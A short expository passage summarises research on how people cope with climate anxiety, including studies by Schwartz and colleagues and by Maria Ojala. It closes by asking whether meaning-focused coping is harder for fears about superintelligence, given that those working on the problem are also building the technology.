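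How people respond to distress seems to matter. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that among 284 American students, climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression in those who took part in collective action. Individual action made no such difference. The students weren't randomly assigned to collective action, so perhaps those who were coping better had more energy to take part.

Maria Ojala surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds for *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012). Some played down the problem and tended to do less about it. Others concentrated on solving it, and they did more but also worried more and felt worse in general. A third approach, which Ojala calls meaning-focused coping, was to take the problem seriously while finding reasons for hope, such as trust that other people are working on it. Children who did this more were happier and more engaged,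 and it seemed to protect the children most focused on solving the problem from feeling bad.

Meaning-focused coping may be harder with AI. A Swedish child could trust that scientists were working on the climate, but many of the people working on the problem of superintelligence are also building the technology they fear. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said his company had no plan yet.
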